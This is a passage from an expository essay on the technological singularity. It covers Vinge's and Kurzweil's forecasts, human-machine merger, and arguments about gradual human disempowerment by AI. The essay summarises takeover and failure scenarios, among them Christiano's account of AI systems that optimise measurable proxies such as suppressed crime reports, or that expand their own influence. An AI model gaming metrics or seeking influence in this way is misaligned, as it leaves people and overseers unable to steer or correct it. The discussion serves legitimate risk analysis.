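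In the same essay, Vinge borrowed an image from Hanson, the economist who debated Yudkowsky. In it, the tasks that only people can do were once a continent, and by the end of the 1900s rising water had reduced them to an archipelago. Vinge suggested recasting much of the discussion as asking whether any of the islands is safe. That question is about the share of tasks left to people, and it has an answer whether or not a superhuman intelligence ever emerges.

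Vinge also thought the change could be sudden. His notes from 2003 allowed for a soft takeoff lasting decades or even more than a century, but extracts from the 2008 essay in Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* describe a research group trying out variations on a general theory until one experiment succeeds and the result transforms the world within hours. He thought this was possible partly because malicious software can spread so quickly. This scenario is very close to the popular picture of one machine waking up, and he never dropped it, though he held several others alongside it.

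### The signs of a singularity that fails

Unlike most people who expected a singularity, Vinge carefully described what the world would look like if he were wrong. In 1993 he considered the possibility that brains were far more powerful than most researchers believed. In that case, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips, and no superhuman intelligence would ever emerge.

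Ten years later he thought he had missed the strongest objection, which is that people might build powerful enough hardware and never learn to organize it into a mind. He summed this up in a half-joking law, under which the greatest possible effectiveness of software, E, rises only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware, H:

E = k × log H

Each doubling of the hardware then adds the same amount to E. A thousandfold improvement adds ten such steps, and the next thousandfold adds only ten more. Thompson and his colleagues later found this pattern in chess and several other fields, though the problem with scales of measurement applies here too.

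Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, listed the symptoms we would see if the objection were right. Software engineers would still be needed to write software. Large projects to exploit the new hardware would fail more and more spectacularly, especially attempts at total automation. Customers would then stop wanting faster chips that nobody could use properly, so manufacturers would slow down, and Moore's law would fail without hitting a physical barrier. He called this period the "Age of Failed Dreams" and imagined nerds in old people's homes in 2040 asking where the singularity was.

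He also sketched three futures without a singularity. In one, the superpowers return to a nuclear confrontation that ends in war. In another, a peaceful and long-lived humanity enjoys a golden age. In the last, civilization repeatedly collapses and recovers over thousands of years, which he found much more plausible than the golden age. He still considered the singularity the most likely outcome short of catastrophe.

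The two symptoms easiest to check have not appeared so far. In 2026, AI systems write a good deal of new software, though engineers still direct and review much of it, and demand for fast chips has risen enormously. This is evidence against an Age of Failed Dreams, but much weaker evidence for superhuman minds, because a glut of technical riches would also create high demand for chips.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

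Kurzweil (2001) complained in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that people misunderstand the future because they expect it to resemble the present. He treated technology as a continuation of biological evolution and argued that in both, each stage produces more capable methods that help create the next, so progress speeds up exponentially. For example, engineers designed early computers with pencils and drawing boards, then used those computers to design better ones.

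One can write the basic version in a line. Let W be the stock of useful knowledge, and suppose that people add to it in proportion to what they already have:

dW/dt = a × W

This is the growth equation from the discussion of Good, with p = 1, and its solution is an ordinary exponential. Kurzweil added a second feedback loop. As a technology proves its worth, people put more money and talent into it, so a also grows. If a grows exponentially, at a rate b, the solution becomes a double exponential,

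W(t) = W₀ × exp[(a₀/b)(e^(bt) − 1)]

in which the doublings come faster and faster.

In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), Kurzweil gave an example of this faster growth. As a student at MIT in the 1960s, he shared a computer that filled half a building and cost tens of millions of dollars. The computer in a 2009 mobile phone was a million times cheaper and a thousand times more powerful, a billionfold gain in computing power per dollar. He expected another billionfold gain within 25 years. A billionfold gain is about thirty doublings, so the doubling time would have to fall from roughly sixteen months to ten.

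Kurzweil's most quoted figure from 2001, that the 21st century will see about 20,000 years of progress at that year's rate, comes from the same kind of arithmetic. If the rate of progress doubles every decade, and we count each decade at the rate it reaches by its end, the century contains 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years of progress. The sum is correct, but it rests on the weak premise that progress has a single measurable rate, covering medicine and transport as well as computing, and that this rate is doubling.

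*Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2025 text that discusses Kurzweil's forecasts, traces the name "singularity" to the point where a mathematical function breaks down. Here the function is the rate of progress. But exponential and double exponential curves stay finite at every date and have no such point, so Kurzweil had to find his date in some other way.

### What the 2045 forecast measures

Kurzweil's two famous forecasts call for different kinds of test. *Machines of Loving Grace* reports his repeated claim that in 2029 an AI will be able to do everything that any human being can do. One could test this forecast by giving a single system those tasks and seeing whether it fails.

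Kurzweil's forecast for 2045 compares total machine intelligence with total human intelligence. On the website for his 2005 book, he explained that he chose that year because the nonbiological intelligence created in it would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time of writing. This total includes every machine in the world and the artificial parts of people's own minds. There were about 6.5 billion people in 2005, so the forecast could be met by 6.5 billion billion machines, each only as capable as an average person, or by far fewer machines that were much more capable. The ratio therefore doesn't indicate how intelligent the best machine would be, though Kurzweil did expect machines to redesign themselves in faster and faster cycles, as Good had.

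Kurzweil's forecast implies that the share of the world's intelligence supplied by unaided human brains will fall to about a billionth. The displacement reading tracks this share.

The factor varies a good deal between his books and statements, and so do the things it compares.

| Date | What he counted | What he compared it with | Factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2045 | Nonbiological intelligence created that year | All human intelligence in 2005 | A billion |
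| 2045 | "Our effective intelligence" after merging | The same before merging | A billion |
| 2045 (2024 book) | Computing power of people joined to AI | What biology gave them | Millions |
| End of the century | The nonbiological portion of "our intelligence" | Unaided human intelligence | Trillions of trillions |

The date depends on which multiple of human intelligence one picks, and nothing in particular happens at a billion. If the total doubled every year and reached a billion times human intelligence in 2045, it would have reached a million times in 2035 and would reach a trillion times in 2055. But at the same growth rate, an estimate of human intelligence that was wrong by a factor of a thousand would move the date by only ten years.

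### Merger as the answer to irrelevance

Kurzweil argues that a person who supplies a billionth of the world's intelligence will not be irrelevant, because people will merge with the machines. So the first chapter of *The Singularity is Near* describes the vast artificial intelligence of the late 21st century as a portion of "our intelligence". By that count, the human share never falls, because the machines' contribution is also ours.

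The merger has become more central to Kurzweil's account over time. On his website, he called it "just the precursor" and said that the singularity would come when technical progress became too fast for unenhanced people to follow. *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) keeps his dates of 2029 and 2045 but defines the singularity as the joining of brains to AI, which would let people keep up. Starting in the 2030s, tiny devices in the bloodstream would connect the outer layers of the brain to computers in the cloud, and people would think partly with artificial neurons.

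Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, reached a similar conclusion without relying on exponential growth. In the 2008 magazine report that also carried Vinge's essay, he argued that the singularity would be a period in which ordinary economic pressures made machines more intelligent with each generation. He expected people to merge with their robots before anyone built a separate superhuman intelligence. He thought machines could not take over from "us" because by then we would already be mixtures of biology and technology, and we would stay ahead by adopting whatever we had used to build the machines.

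That reassurance depends on the merger coming first. The merger needs a soft takeoff, because nobody could join with machines that had gone from ordinary to superhuman in a couple of days. In 2005 Vinge listed Kurzweil's book among the accounts of such a takeoff.

### Selected milestones and curves that level off

Some critics attacked the trend Kurzweil started from. In his 2005 book he plotted lists of milestones, such as the first cells, the first tools, printing and the computer, and showed that the gaps between them shrink steadily toward the present. But people remember recent events better than distant ones. If a historian picks events from 1,000, 300, 100, 30 and 10 years ago because they seem about equally important, the gaps are 700, 200, 70 and 20 years, which looks like dramatic acceleration. A historian with the same habit would have produced the same pattern in 1900 or 1500.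 Kurzweil replied by plotting fifteen lists from different sources, which rules out the charge that he picked the events to suit himself but doesn't help if all the compilers shared the same bias toward the recent past.

In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008) doubted that there had been any acceleration, and compared his own life with his grandmother's. Between the 1880s and the 1960s she had seen the arrival of electric light, cars, airplanes, antibiotics and nuclear power, and child mortality in industrialized countries had fallen by 80%. Since his own birth in 1956 he could point mainly to computers and reproductive technology. This is also a selection of milestones, as a reader showed in the comments by posting a long list of changes since about 1957, from heart pacemakers to container shipping. The child mortality figure is Nordmann's best evidence, because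 calculating it didn't require judging which inventions were important.

His more damaging criticism was of extrapolation itself. Moore's law held partly because chipmakers adopted it as their plan and spent vast sums on meeting it. Nobody has such a plan for biology or brain science, so there is no reason to expect the same curve there. His example was brain-computer links, which let people send a computer 2 bits per minute in 2002 and 40 by 2006. Enthusiasts projected that the links would be as fast as speech by 2020. Nordmann objected that sending those bits took intense concentration, and that nobody knew enough about how thoughts correspond to brain activity to remove this limit.

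The extrapolation was wrong about 2020, as Nordmann said, but it was less foolish than he made it sound. In 2023, teams at Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, reported implants that turned paralyzed patients' attempts to speak into text at 60 to 80 words a minute, about half the speed of conversation.

The physicist Theodore Modis, whose compilation of milestones Kurzweil had used, argued that natural growth follows S-curves, which look exponential early on and later flatten out. When a standard S-curve has reached a given percentage of its ceiling, it is that same percentage below the matching exponential. At 1% of the ceiling, the gap is only 1%, and no realistic set of measurements could tell the two curves apart. Less than seven doubling times later, the S-curve has reached half its ceiling and is only half as high as the exponential.

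Kurzweil accepted that each technology levels off, but argued that another then takes over. He described the integrated circuits of Moore's law as the fifth way of building computers to show exponential growth, after electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. His history is sound, but it doesn't guarantee that a sixth will follow.

Vinge (2005), in *Talk for USENIX'05*, needed exponential growth in hardware to continue only long enough to create our successors. This seems the better reply, because growth can level off without refuting him, provided it does so above the human level. Even a critic such as Hawkins, the inventor of the Palm handheld computer, expected machines more intelligent than people, possibly quite soon. He expected no runaway growth, because exponential growth uses up resources exponentially and intelligence depends largely on experience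 and training. If he is right, Vinge's prediction of superhuman intelligence would hold, but growth would stop short of Kurzweil's trillions of trillions.

Vinge also conceded much of Nordmann's point, agreeing that anyone who uses trends to make outright forecasts is likely to be embarrassed. He claimed only that a couple of trends raise the possibility of a singularity.

### Does a person who merges stay relevant?

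Suppose the technology works and a woman joins her brain to an artificial one of equal power. Her biological brain stays the same while the artificial part doubles in power every year. After ten years, her original brain supplies about 0.1% of the combined power. She is then part of a very influential system, but it isn't obvious that she has much influence over it.

Defenders of merger can argue that the organic 0.1% is the part that matters. In his 2010 talk, Vinge paraphrased the novelist David Brin's suggestion that the computer would supply scalable processing power while the organic part kept wanting things and setting goals, as people have always been good at doing. A small part can direct a large one, but this works only if the artificial part can't set goals more effectively, or if something prevents it from doing so.

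Chess is a discouraging precedent for human-computer teams. Vinge recommended such teams in 1993, and in the mid-2000s a good player with a good program could beat the program alone. Programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little or nothing. In 2010 Vinge noted the general problem that the human side of humanity-plus-networks is limited to a few billion people, while the machine side has much more room to grow.

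In his essay *Who am I — What am I*, Kurzweil also asked whether the enlarged being is still the same person. He started from the idea that he is the collection of molecules in his body, but rejected it because the body keeps replacing them. He concluded that a person is a pattern that persists, like the one water makes as it flows past rocks in a stream. If so, a person can survive having their brain replaced or extended a little at a time.

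Vinge was less sure. He thought an immortal mind would have to keep growing, because one that never grew would resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years. He then asked what "fellow-feeling" that mind, once it was great enough, could have with the soul it had originally been. Kurzweil's pattern doesn't resolve this, because a person can survive without keeping any influence, just as a retired founder may be the same person who started the company and still have no say in how it is run.

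People who don't merge have no such answer. Kurzweil's earlier definition makes the singularity the point at which they can no longer follow what is happening. The most Vinge could hope for on their behalf was kind treatment, perhaps including "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves". They would then only appear to be in charge, like the loan officer who signs 500 approvals in an afternoon. One contributor to *comments on Vinge's Singularity*, an online discussion of his paper, was less worried, arguing that if a fraction of humanity passed out of sight, the rest would barely notice, and the fraction would still have to deal with them to command physical power. On that view, ordinary people would stay relevant for as long as machines needed them for physical work.

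Vinge gave two reasons why the future might need ordinary people. Machines might never overcome some of their weaknesses compared with living things, just as higher animals still can't survive without much of the rest of life. And since disaster can strike any kind of being, he thought that later minds should welcome humans as an "all-purpose backup". The first reason would make people relevant because some things would stop without them. The second is a reason to keep people alive, but being a backup would give them no say in what happens.

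### How the dates stand in 2026

In 2003, 2008 and 2010, Vinge stood by his original window of 2005 to 2030. He died in 2024, and the window has a little over four years left. In his later talks he set a high standard for meeting it, requiring creatures that surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension. AI systems in 2026 surpass most people in many of these dimensions, but nobody has shown that they do so in all of them. Under his Internet Scenario, somebody could already argue that humanity plus its networks and AI systems is a superhuman being, though he predicted that this argument would be hard to settle.

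Kurzweil's 2029 forecast looks more plausible now than most experts would have guessed when he made it, at least for work done on a computer. Taken literally, "everything that any human being can do" also includes nursing, plumbing and looking after small children, and no robot is close to doing these as well as people.

Kurzweil's hardware forecast has so far been far too high. He expected computation per dollar to grow another billionfold within 25 years of 2009, which implied about a millionfold gain by 2026. Going by the list prices and rated speeds of consumer graphics cards, the actual gain is somewhere between thirty and a thousand times, depending on the precision of the calculations. AI has advanced quickly anyway, because companies bought far more chips and researchers wrote better software, so his forecast for AI has held up better than the hardware trend he mainly based it on.

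The merger is further behind than the AI. Brain implants are still in small trials, mostly with paralyzed patients, and nothing available in 2026 lets a healthy person think with the help of artificial neurons. Even on Kurzweil's schedule, machines can do everything people can in 2029, but the merger starts only in the 2030s and isn't complete until 2045. For up to sixteen years, most people would live alongside machines that could replace them, without the merger that he expects to keep people relevant.

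## Gradual displacement: people losing their share of work and decisions

On the displacement view, the singularity is the period before Kurzweil's merger of humans and machines, when machines can already replace people and people gradually lose work and decisions to them. This can happen without a machine rebellion, because employers, governments and private individuals each have sensible reasons to hand over the next task.

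### From Butler to Christiano

The idea that machines could gradually displace people dates back to at least June 1863, when a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius" by Samuel Butler, a young sheep farmer who later became a novelist. Butler described machines as a new kingdom of life that was evolving much faster than plants or animals, with human users doing the selecting. He wrote that people were building their own successors as rulers of the earth, and would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people.

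Butler expected the machines to treat us kindly, because they would need people to build, feed and repair them. But he thought this dependence would last only until machines could reproduce without us, a prospect he considered very remote.

Butler's letter is partly a joke, and it ends by calling for the destruction of every machine. If that was impossible, he wrote, then our servitude had already begun. One way to measure human relevance is to ask what would stop if people stopped working. Butler was asking the reverse, which is what people could still do if the machines stopped.

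Butler reworked the idea in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), and Alan Turing mentioned the novel in *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory* (1951), a lecture to the '51 Society in Manchester. Turing expected intellectuals to oppose thinking machines for fear of losing their jobs. He thought the machines would soon outstrip us, because they wouldn't die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. At some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as they do in Butler. His account mixes the two readings. The machines overtake us quickly, much as in Good's explosion, but Turing spoke of machines in the plural and didn't say that one of them would outstrip us before the others.

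Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave the idea its modern form in *What failure looks like* (2019), which describes a slow failure and a sudden one. He thought failure would probably not look like the stereotyped catastrophe, in which one malicious system surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everybody. In the slow failure, machine learning makes us much better at getting whatever we can measure. A police force can measure reported crime more easily than safety, for example, so a system trained on its figures might learn to discourage people from reporting crimes. As such systems take over more decisions, the figures keep improving while people lose sight of what they were for. In the sudden failure, training produces patterns of behavior that expand their own influence until there is a breakdown. Only the slow failure is displacement in the full sense, though in both cases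 people have already handed work to many systems.

### Why societies serve the people in them

The fullest version of the argument comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They make six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep these systems in line deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also do it without trying, because the systems need their labor and thought.
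3. As machines replace that labor and thought, people lose influence of both kinds.
4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. When one system stops serving people, it can drag the others with it.
6. If this goes far enough, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes. The loss could be permanent, and people might not survive it.

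The argument depends mostly on the idea that people have influence because others need them. A government that wants a productive workforce will build schools and clinics even if its ministers don't care about children. We rarely notice this influence because every society has had it.

Some readers think the opening claim is too generous to existing societies. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 policy questions that came up in the United States between 1981 and 2002, and concluded that citizens generally lost when most of them disagreed with economic elites or organized interests. This counts against the view that societies serve people mainly because people vote. But it also makes the rest of the argument more worrying, because if votes count for so little, people must owe much of what they get to being needed.

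The six claims require machines that can replace people in nearly every role, which is a demanding condition even if many different machines share those roles. None of the claims requires machines that design better machines, or a single machine ahead of the others.

### The economy

People are both the workforce and the customers. Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at about 70% of US output and payments for labor at about 60%. Coffee growers and shippers work mostly for their own benefit, and the coffee reaches drinkers because drinkers have money, mainly from wages. If machines do the work, that money will by default go elsewhere, and firms will produce for whoever has it.

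Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to more complicated ones. A person still had to decide when a calculation was worth doing. AI could increasingly decide that too, which would leave fewer tasks for people to move to.

Competition pushes firms to hand over decisions as well as tasks to AI, because a firm that has a person check every decision will be slower than a rival that doesn't. *Gradual disempowerment*, a guide from the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, imagines a company board that rejects its AI's advice, after which the share price collapses because the AI had the better strategy. The first firms to hand over decisions don't see this as losing power, because they make more money.

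Employers also pay taxes and follow safety rules when they hire people, but few such rules apply when they run AI systems. The change can begin before the machines are good enough to replace people. If students expect machines to take over translation, fewer will train as translators, and firms will invest in translation software instead. The shortage of translators then becomes a reason to use the software.

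### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues make a less familiar argument about culture. They treat ideas, customs and stories as things that compete to spread, which until now they could do only through people. A useful recipe spread because it helped the people who used it. Harmful ideologies could also spread, but there was a limit to how harmful they could get, because an ideology that ruined the community that believed in it usually disappeared along with that community.

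AI systems can also create, choose and pass on ideas, so an idea could spread even if its human followers do badly, or if it has none. The paper's small example is Sydney, an unstable and occasionally hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted in early 2023. Users shared the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behavior in a model from a different company. Sydney did little harm, and people did most of the spreading because they found it entertaining, so it is only weak evidence that ideas can spread without depending on people.

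The cultural argument matters mostly because culture shapes what people want. Consumers and voters might keep all their formal power but use it to get what their AI companions, entertainers and news services have taught them to want. Measuring how much money people have would not reveal this influence.

### The state

States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that this need helped make governments more responsive. Rulers who wanted educated workers and motivated soldiers had reason to offer schooling and political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse his orders.

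States that live on oil money give some idea of what happens when a government needs its citizens less. Their governments depend less on taxing citizens, so they can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite and give less attention to everyone else. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might be in a similar position. Unlike an oil state, it could also automate the police and the army, so there would be no officers to refuse orders.

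Elections might continue throughout. Politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law says, and then vote on the result.

The oil comparison is the best evidence for this part of the argument, but it is far from decisive. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. The danger may therefore be greater in countries with weak institutions than in those where citizens already firmly control the state.

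### How one loss hastens the next

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections we usually expect to correct these systems carry harmful influence just as easily. Governments regulate markets, and public opinion restrains governments, but the tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape both government policy and public attitudes to smoking.

They also argue that solving the problem in one place can move it to another. Suppose machines take most jobs and the government taxes AI companies to give everyone an income. People have enough money again, but they now depend on payments from a state that no longer needs their taxes. The economy serves them only as long as the state chooses to make it, and they have less bargaining power than they had as workers. Giving voters more direct control over the state in response would make the state more dependent on whatever shapes voters'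 opinions.

The links can indeed work in either direction, but that doesn't tell us which direction will be stronger. Tom Davidson, one of the researchers behind the estimates for a software explosion, objected that people start out in charge of all three systems and could use their wealth and votes to protect their position. David Krueger and his co-authors' main reason for expecting the harmful influences to be stronger is competition. A firm or country that keeps people involved at a high cost tends to lose ground to one that doesn't. How much that matters depends on how high the cost is, which nobody has measured for a whole society.

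### Relative and absolute disempowerment

In relative disempowerment, people stay wealthy but control a shrinking share of the economy, culture and government. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer meet their basic needs, even in an economy that looks rich.

Kulveit and colleagues compare relative disempowerment in culture to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools let their artists produce more elaborate work and reach larger audiences. In some ways their cultures are more vibrant than ever, but these peoples still have little influence on the countries around them.

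A simple calculation shows how relative disempowerment could happen in the economy. Suppose people's output starts at 100 and grows by 2% a year, while machines' output starts at 1 and grows by 50% a year.

| Year | Human output | Machine output | Machine share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| 5 | 110 | 7.6 | 6% |
| 10 | 122 | 58 | 32% |
| 12 | 127 | 130 | 51% |
| 15 | 135 | 438 | 76% |
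| 20 | 149 | 3,325 | 96% |

Nothing special happens in any year. People produce more every year than they did the year before, and the machines never speed up in percentage terms, so there is no runaway in the sense of the growth equation. Yet the machine share goes from 10% to 90% in about 11 years. Going from 10% to 90% means that the ratio of machine to human output rises from 1/9 to 9, which is an 81-fold increase. The ratio grows by a factor of 1.5/1.02, or about 1.47, each year, so the change takes

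ln 81 ÷ ln 1.47 ≈ 11.4 years.

The starting level affects when this happens, but not how long it takes. If machine output began at 0.1 instead of 1, the change would come six years later. The growth rates matter far more. If mach

ines' output grew by 10% a year, the same change would take 58 years, giving societies two generations to get used to it.

Fifty percent a year for twenty years is a strong assumption, since machines need power stations and factories as well as software. The calculation also leaves out who owns the machines and who directs them. But it shows that a quick transition doesn't require an explosion. In year 5, machines would produce 6% of output, and an observer might reasonably conclude that people had little to worry about.

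Absolute disempowerment requires people and machines to compete for something whose supply can't grow. Suppose everyone rents land in one market and spends the same fraction of their income on it, and firms run by machines keep what they earn. The share of the land that people rent then falls from 99% to about 4% over twenty years, although their output rises by 49%. They could afford plenty of films and medical advice, which machines would make very cheap, but not much food. Anyone who owned the land or the machines, however, would do extremely well.

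### Living on the returns

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist known for his work on digital contracts, argued that people need not share the fate of horses because people can own property. Horses owned nothing, and when engines made them useless, their owners fed most of them to dogs. Some people already live on trust funds and have no skills that an employer would pay for. Szabo thought that everyone could eventually live like these heirs, on the profits of companies whose machines did the work. People without shares would polish the heirs' nails or entertain them with sports until they had saved enough to buy shares.

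Szabo regarded the singularity as an essentially religious idea, and he expected vast numbers of specialized machines instead of a general intelligence. But he also expected those machines to do nearly all the intellectual work, so he accepted much of what the displacement reading predicts, though he denied that it would make people poor.

His point holds in the example. After twenty years, a 5% tax on machine output would bring people 166, more than the 149 they produce themselves. Their income would be about three times what it was at the start, but still only about 9% of all income, so they would be both rich and relatively disempowered.

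Szabo made his reply conditional on ownership remaining secure. He called this the wild card, because owners already lose control of computers to malicious software, and he thought security was the real issue. Christiano has made the related point that if property were perfectly secure, people who disliked the AI race could ignore it and live on their own land.

Property also has to keep its value, and owning the most valuable assets of one period doesn't guarantee owning those of the next. Kulveit and colleagues cite a 2025 essay by Beren Millidge, who pointed out that English landowners entered the industrial revolution in a very strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

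Davidson answered that people could have AI systems invest for them, much as they now use venture capitalists. A reply on Kulveit's behalf pointed out that in 2025 most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to buy shares in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good their advice was. It added that living on savings is less secure than living on wages, because a pensioner who loses a pension might starve, unlike someone who loses their savings but can still work.

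Another commenter pointed out that restrictions on investors would hold back AI systems at least as much as people, and would mainly help the small group allowed to invest. Davidson agreed, and took this as a reason to worry about a few people getting too much power. The same disagreement appears in the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, where a critic argued that companies already work quite well for their shareholders, who have little idea what the companies are doing. The critic expected AI-run companies to hand most of their profits to human owners and asked how those owners would lose their purchasing power.

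That seems a good question, and the paper doesn't really answer it. If the critic is right, humanity as a whole could keep its share of the economy while almost every individual lost theirs. A few thousand people might own nearly everything, and the other eight billion would depend on their generosity.

Ownership also gives people less control than it seems to. Kulveit's example is Britain's tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which collects money in the king's name although the king has almost no say in how it is spent. A commenter objected that kings hadn't lost this power gradually. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later kings gave way partly because they knew what had happened to the others. If that history is a guide, human owners would lose control through something closer to a violent takeover than a quiet transition. The objection is fair, but the owners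 would still lose control, even if they might notice it happening.

### Comparative advantage

Economists have another reason to expect people to keep their jobs, which they call comparative advantage. Someone who is worse than a machine at every task can still have work if they are less far behind at some tasks than at others.

Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 100 contracts or inspect 10 houses, while a person can write one contract or inspect one house. The machine is faster at both, but in the time it takes to inspect a house it could have written 10 contracts, while a person could have written only one. If there aren't enough machines to do everything, machines should write the contracts and people should inspect the houses.

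This shows that people will have something useful to do, but it doesn't show that they can live on the pay. Instead of hiring a person to inspect a house, a customer can hire a machine that does it in a tenth of an hour. If machine time costs $1,000 an hour, the person can charge up to $100. If companies build so many machines that an hour costs $1, the person can charge at most 10 cents.

David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, accepts that comparative advantage might always leave people some job in principle, but argues that dealing with people also has costs. They are slow and unreliable compared with machines, and it may come to seem irresponsible to involve them in fast and important work. In the example, if arranging an inspection by a person and checking the result cost 20 cents, nobody would hire a person at any wage.

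Rising wages wouldn't rule out displacement either. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, based on work by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages grow at first and then collapse before machines have taken over every task. Wages grow because cheap machine work makes the tasks that still need people more valuable. They collapse when so few of those tasks are left that too many people are competing to do them.

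Comparative advantage is therefore a good reply to the claim that machines must leave people with nothing to do. It is more reassuring if machines stay scarce and expensive, and for jobs where customers particularly want a person, such as sports or nail salons in Szabo's account, because there a machine isn't a substitute at any price. An economy in which most people did such jobs might have full employment, but machines would still have displaced people from most other work.

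### AI systems that represent their owners

The objection that has divided researchers most is that aligned AI systems, meaning ones that do what the people they work for want, would help people keep their influence. If everybody had one, they could ask it whether they were losing influence and what to do about it. It would look after their investments, warn them about manipulation and negotiate with other people's systems. If nearly everyone hated the outcome, that would be a sign that the systems weren't aligned.

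Davidson made a version of this objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), saying that the case for gradual disempowerment is convincing only when it relies on misaligned AI or on a few people seizing power. He guessed that disempowerment without either was about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He also questioned whether handing over decisions was bad, since people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and an aligned AI might increase their effective control by making better decisions for them.

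Kulveit replied by asking whom the government's AI systems would be aligned to. If they serve the state as an institution, ministers and voters may end up approving decisions they have no real part in. If they serve the president personally, the country is heading toward dictatorship. Making the systems more obedient doesn't determine which of these happens. Davidson asked why the ministers wouldn't foresee this and change the systems' goals, and why a system that served the state wouldn't protect its citizens.

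Another exchange concerned advice from AI. An honest AI might accurately warn its user that people are losing control and that only a radical reform of government would help. But the warning would be of little use if the AI then refused to explain how to bring about that reform because its developer had told it not to help users destabilize governments.

People might also ignore good advice. In the discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one commenter proposed a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", under which an AI that satisfies the wishes of unwise people doesn't make them wiser. A person may want both an easy life now and some influence in thirty years, and an AI can serve one of these wishes only by working against the other. An AI that always favored the long-term wish might be wiser, but it would be making that choice for its owner.

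Christiano had earlier estimated how much influence people would lose through this sort of short-sightedness. Suppose unaligned AI systems hold 1% of the world's resources and spend all of it on influencing the future, while people hold 99% and spend a tenth of that, or 9.9% of all resources, the same way. The AI systems then get about 9% of the influence, nine times their share of the resources. He regarded this as a one-time loss, and people would still have most of the influence.

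Aligned AI would make absolute disempowerment much less likely, because almost nobody wants to starve and the AI would act on that preference. It would do less to prevent relative disempowerment, since many people might be happy to let a capable system make their decisions. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that a society of flourishing people managed by benevolent machines could look like a utopia. The change to such a society could still count as a singularity, if the term means people becoming less relevant than their machines.

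### Noticing in time

A slow loss of control should at least be visible. Davidson argued that people could deal with the problems as they appeared, whereas a coup or an AI takeover might not become apparent until it was too late. The critic on LessWrong similarly argued that if people were starving while the economy built gold statues in honor of AI gods, a politician could surely win an election by promising to stop building them.

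Kulveit and colleagues expect people to notice that they are being displaced and still find it hard to act. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the profit on lobbying and advertising. A country that limits AI may fall behind one that doesn't. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* added that patriotism about an AI race with China seems easier to stir up than to control.

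Krueger suggested that leaders might also cooperate in their own replacement. Someone might accept a deal that makes them rich and powerful for a hundred years and lets their AI act freely afterwards. If enough leaders took such deals, the others would need short-term power to compete. Even leaders who all want to slow down would have to agree on how to share the benefits, and there is no obviously fair way to do that.

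These are real obstacles, but governments have overcome similar ones. They agreed to phase out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, even though manufacturers had profits at stake and any country could have gained by cheating. But replacing those chemicals was fairly cheap, and giving up most of the growth in the worked example would cost much more.

The critic asked for a concrete story, plausible at every step, in which power ends up with AI systems that no human agrees with, rather than with shareholders or dictators. The critic also named some conditions that would make this outcome unlikely, including no major world war and no strong legal rights for AI systems before they are fully aligned. One of the paper's authors largely agreed about the conditions and expected the condition on AI rights to fail first, since an AI that can own property no longer needs a human owner. The same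 author conceded that the paper doesn't properly explain how gradual disempowerment relates to a takeover, and thought gradual disempowerment was worth studying partly because it makes a takeover more likely. Nobody seems to have supplied a story that satisfies the critics yet, and the case for relative disempowerment is much stronger than the case for absolute disempowerment.

The time available to respond also depends on how long the change can be reversed. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI employees. He argued that they could not then go back, because the system they had created would be much more powerful than they were, and almost everyone doing anything in the world would be an AI that didn't want to undo the change. Subramanyam Sahoo argued in 2026 that people lose abilities they stop using, so each round of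 delegation makes the next one harder to refuse.

The worked example may understate how hard the change would be to reverse, because it treats human and machine output as separate. In the example, if people switched off all the machines after twenty years, they would still have an output of 149, more than they started with. But if machines ran the power grid by then, and nobody had trained as a grid engineer for fifteen years, human output would collapse too.

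## Many machines instead of one mind: the case against a single superintelligence

Szabo expects vast numbers of specialized machines, and other critics of the intelligence explosion agree that no single machine will be at the center of the transition. Some of them deny that intelligence is one quantity, and others argue that it belongs to groups more than to individuals. Hanson's claim that innovation comes from a whole economy is similar. If these critics are right, there will be no single superintelligent event. That doesn't mean people will stay relevant, though some of the critics write as if it did.

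### Specialists against a general machine

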